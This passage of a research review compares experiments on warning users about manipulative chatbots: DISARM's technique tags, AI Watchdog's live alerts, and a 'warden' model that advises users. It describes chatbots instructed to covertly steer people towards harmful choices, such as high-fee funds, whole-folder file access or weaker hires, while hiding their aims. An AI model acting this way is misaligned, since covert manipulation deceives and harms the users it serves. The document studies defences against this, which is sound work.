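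Before the main experiment, the DISARM team interviewed 12 people from their own networks, all of whom held or were studying for a degree. Each participant tried a prototype, then went back over the chat together with a researcher. Participants found the tags helpful because the tags named something they had already half noticed. One had felt that the chatbot was pushing but "didn't know how".

The interviews led to several changes:

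- Hardly anyone used a large panel that listed every technique with excerpts, so the team replaced it with the folded summary.
- People wanted simple categories first and details only on request, so the tags show one of three kinds of pressure and leave the technique's name to the scan.
- The first notice sometimes appeared before people had finished reading the reply, so the team delayed it.
- People often recognised the manipulation without help and saw little reason to open the explanations, so the team made the chatbot subtler.

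### Twelve points less belief change

The main experiment had 488 participants in the US. They rated eight statements, such as "Overworking can lead to better outcomes," from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then chose one of the two to four topics on which their belief and confidence were lowest, and sent the chatbot seven to ten messages about it.

Both groups talked to the same chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had instructions to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing it. For example, if someone asked about managing money, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

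| Average result | Without disclosures (250 people) | With disclosures (238 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the statement beforehand (0–100) | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Increase in confidence | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| "Had good intentions" (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| "Ethical" (1–7) | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| "Capable" (1–7) | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Advice was biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
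| Plan to act on some of the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The reported reduction of 78% is the 12-point difference divided by the control group's 15.3 points. Individual shifts varied widely, so the difference is only half a standard deviation (d = 0.50), a medium effect. The published standard errors imply a range of roughly 60% to nearly 100% for the reduction.

Participants who received the disclosures trusted the chatbot much less, especially its ethics and intentions. Their opinion of its ability fell less, so they seem to have concluded that it was fairly competent but not acting in their interest. They were also less inclined to follow its advice, though this difference was smaller than the differences in trust.

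The software recorded when people opened the explanations, but the paper doesn't report how often they did. Many participants may have read only the notice, the tags and the summary.

The researchers also sorted the 1,927 messages from people who had the disclosures into 16 kinds of response, which they grouped into five categories:

| What the user did | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
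| Went along with the chatbot | 40.5% | Thanking it for the suggestion |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | "Provide citations." |
| Tried to change how it answered | 24.0% | "could you stop pushing the paid apps" |
| Reacted with doubt, unease or anger | 7.0% | "Interesting, I am not sure I believe you" |
| Challenged its motives | 4.6% | "are you trying to manipulate me" |

Few people accused the chatbot of manipulation, even though the interface had warned them about it. They usually disputed its advice or asked for something more specific. The figure for going along probably overstates how often people did so after a warning, because it includes the two or three messages each person sent before the notice appeared, which would make up at least a quarter of the total. The researchers didn't classify the control group's messages, so it is unclear how much of the pushback the disclosures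 caused.

People who went along with the chatbot more often also shifted further towards its aim (r = 0.28). The researchers acknowledge that pushing back may not have protected the others, since people who were hard to persuade may simply have argued more.

### Labels from the chatbot's own plan

Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan in which it chose at most one technique and one motive. DISARM used these choices as its labels.

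The team had first tried to label the replies from the text alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies, with only moderate agreement (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49). An LLM classifier agreed with them barely more than chance (kappas of 0.01 to 0.11). With that classifier, DISARM would often have given users a confident explanation of the wrong technique.

The plan also contains the chatbot's aim, so DISARM could display a motive that no reader could have inferred from the text with certainty.

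The labels could still be wrong, because a chatbot might plan to use guilt but write something that reads as concern. No one in the interviews rejected a label outright, but this is weak evidence that the labels are accurate, like the expert's approval of the labels for the charity dialogues.

The experiment therefore tests disclosure with most of the detector's errors removed. In ordinary use, DISARM would need a detector that works from the conversation alone. The trained detectors in the airline study suggest that this is possible for a narrow question, but DISARM must identify a technique, a phrase and a motive for each flagged reply.

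### Would a simple warning have been enough?

DISARM combines a general warning with tags, explanations and a summary. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the effect to any one component and suggest testing each one separately. No group received only a warning that the chatbot might be manipulative, so the study doesn't show how much naming the techniques added.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to a chatbot instructed to change their political views, some participants read that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. This general warning reduced the change in their views by about 46%. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would argue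 for, but this made no significant difference. If a general warning worked equally well in DISARM, it would account for more than half of the 78% reduction.

The warning has to concern persuasion, however. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 people in the UK talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
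|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The fuller disclosure roughly halved the shift. That disclosure included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and its instruction to conceal its goal, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these mattered.

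Even warnings about persuasion don't always work, as the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed. After people chose a book, the researchers explained the chatbot's instructions and let people swap their book for a dollar. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, whether or not people had seen the warning and "Sponsored" labels. Learning that a product is sponsored may not lead shoppers to doubt the chatbot's description of it.

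DISARM's design also allows other explanations for its result. The full summary appeared at the end of the conversation, just before people rated their belief again. Someone who has just read that most of a chatbot's replies were manipulative may not want to admit that it changed their mind.

The statements themselves are another possible cause. Three of the eight are about what AI can do, such as "AI can help with decision making", and a fourth is about whether companies act in users' interests. Of the 238 people with disclosures, 100 discussed one of these four. Learning that a chatbot was manipulating them gave these people a reason to lower their rating, whatever they thought of its arguments. The researchers found no sign that DISARM's effect varied by topic, which counts against this as the main explanation, but some groups were very small, so the test could have missed a difference.

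### Live warnings from real detectors

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) tested alerts from a classifier that read the conversation as it happened. An animated dog in the browser delivered the alerts, which covered five patterns, including flattery, brand favouritism and changes the user hadn't asked for. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used these patterns at set points.

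People who received no help followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those who received live alerts followed 53.7%. Explaining the patterns beforehand didn't significantly reduce this figure, nor did requiring a written response to each alert. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

The alerts changed what people did without making them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies themselves, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how aware of manipulation they reported being. Perhaps an alert makes people pause over a recommendation even if they don't remember or accept the alert's reason. If so, naming the techniques accurately may matter less than DISARM's design assumes.

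In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) used a second language model, the "warden", as an adviser. The warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read a participant's conversation with Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and stronger model. The warden couldn't see the stronger model's private reasoning or block its replies. After each reply, it either sent the participant a private note or sent nothing.

The warden was prompted to step in for clear manipulation, such as guilt, false urgency or growing pressure after a refusal, and to ignore routine requests. Each note contained a risk level and two or three sentences of advice, including one concrete action.

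The 120 participants each made four decisions, two with a manipulative assistant and two with an honest one. Some participants had the warden and the others didn't. Participants made the decision the manipulative assistant was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it.

| Decision | What the manipulator wanted | Reduction in its success | What happened with an honest assistant |
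|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 points | The warden sometimes treated sound advice as manipulation |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | Access to the whole home folder | 39 points | Users often offered single files instead of a folder |
| Choosing a plan to pitch to a board | A riskier plan with a worse expected result | 38 points | Users chose the better plan more often |
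| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points | The warden mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The reduction for hiring was not statistically significant.

The warden succeeded where the DISARM team's classifier failed, but the warden's task was easier. It only had to detect that something was wrong and suggest what to do, without choosing one technique from a long list or agreeing with a human labeller.

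Its suggestions may have produced much of the benefit. In one investment conversation, it told the participant to stick to their expected-value calculations, which pointed to the best fund. In a conversation about files, it explained that a website project didn't need access to the whole home folder. Both notes would help even someone who didn't care whether the assistant was manipulative. The experiment therefore shows the value of a second opinion as well as a warning, and a second opinion is especially useful when the decision has a right answer.

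Wachowiak and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of a warning alone, using simulations in which language models played the users. The manipulators' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could send full notes than when it could send only a fixed risk warning. That suggests the content matters, but the simulated users generally followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did. The researchers say they still need to test this with real users.

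The simulations also suggest that the warden doesn't have to be a leading model. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with one no more capable than the simulated user, and 10.8% with one as capable as the manipulator.

### The cost when the assistant is honest

Every participant in the DISARM experiment talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. Any interface that made people reject the chatbot's advice would have looked successful, even if its labels were random.

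The DISARM researchers worry about indiscriminate distrust, but they don't suggest testing the disclosures with an honest assistant in future work. Their data contain one hint of a wider loss of trust. Agreement that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind fell by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale among people who saw the disclosures, compared with 0.06 among those who didn't. By then, the researchers had told both groups about the manipulation. Orchinik and Rand's results are more encouraging, as they found no significant effect of their warning on general trust in AI. But participants in both studies talked only to chatbots that were trying to persuade them, so neither study shows whether disclosures or warnings would lead people to reject good advice.

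In the warden experiment, people with an honest assistant made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with the warden than without it. In one conversation about files, the warden objected to a reasonable request to read the website's own folder. In another, about investments, it treated an honest assistant's emphasis on the best fund as an attempt to steer the user.

This cost is much smaller than the 35-point benefit with a manipulative assistant, but honest assistants may be much more common. Suppose that a missed good decision is as bad as a manipulated one, and that *p* is the share of conversations in which the assistant is manipulative. The warden breaks even when

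35.0 × *p* = 8.6 × (1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 0.20. At these rates, the warden would improve decisions overall only if more than one conversation in five involved a manipulator. If one in 20 did, then in 1,000 conversations it would prevent about 18 manipulated decisions and spoil about 82 good ones.

The estimate is rough because it comes from only 240 honest conversations. It also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Giving a malicious assistant access to every file could do lasting damage, whereas sending an honest one a single file wastes only a little time. A warden would therefore make most sense for decisions that are risky and hard to reverse. Wachowiak and colleagues regard false alarms as the main obstacle to using wardens in practice, and plan to improve the prompts or fine-tune dedicated models.

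Even a correct warning may have a downside. The DISARM researchers fear that an interface like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have left after the notice. The airline customer would do better to leave the chat and request the refund than to argue with the assistant.

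How often a warning is useful also depends on how often a chatbot has an opportunity to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes an experiment on a chatbot platform with 3,160 recruits. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The subject rarely came up, so their views moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation in a survey experiment. A warden watching the covert chatbot would have had few attempts at persuasion to catch and many ordinary conversations in which to raise a false alarm. A sales assistant has far more opportunities to persuade, since its customers usually come to talk about what to buy.
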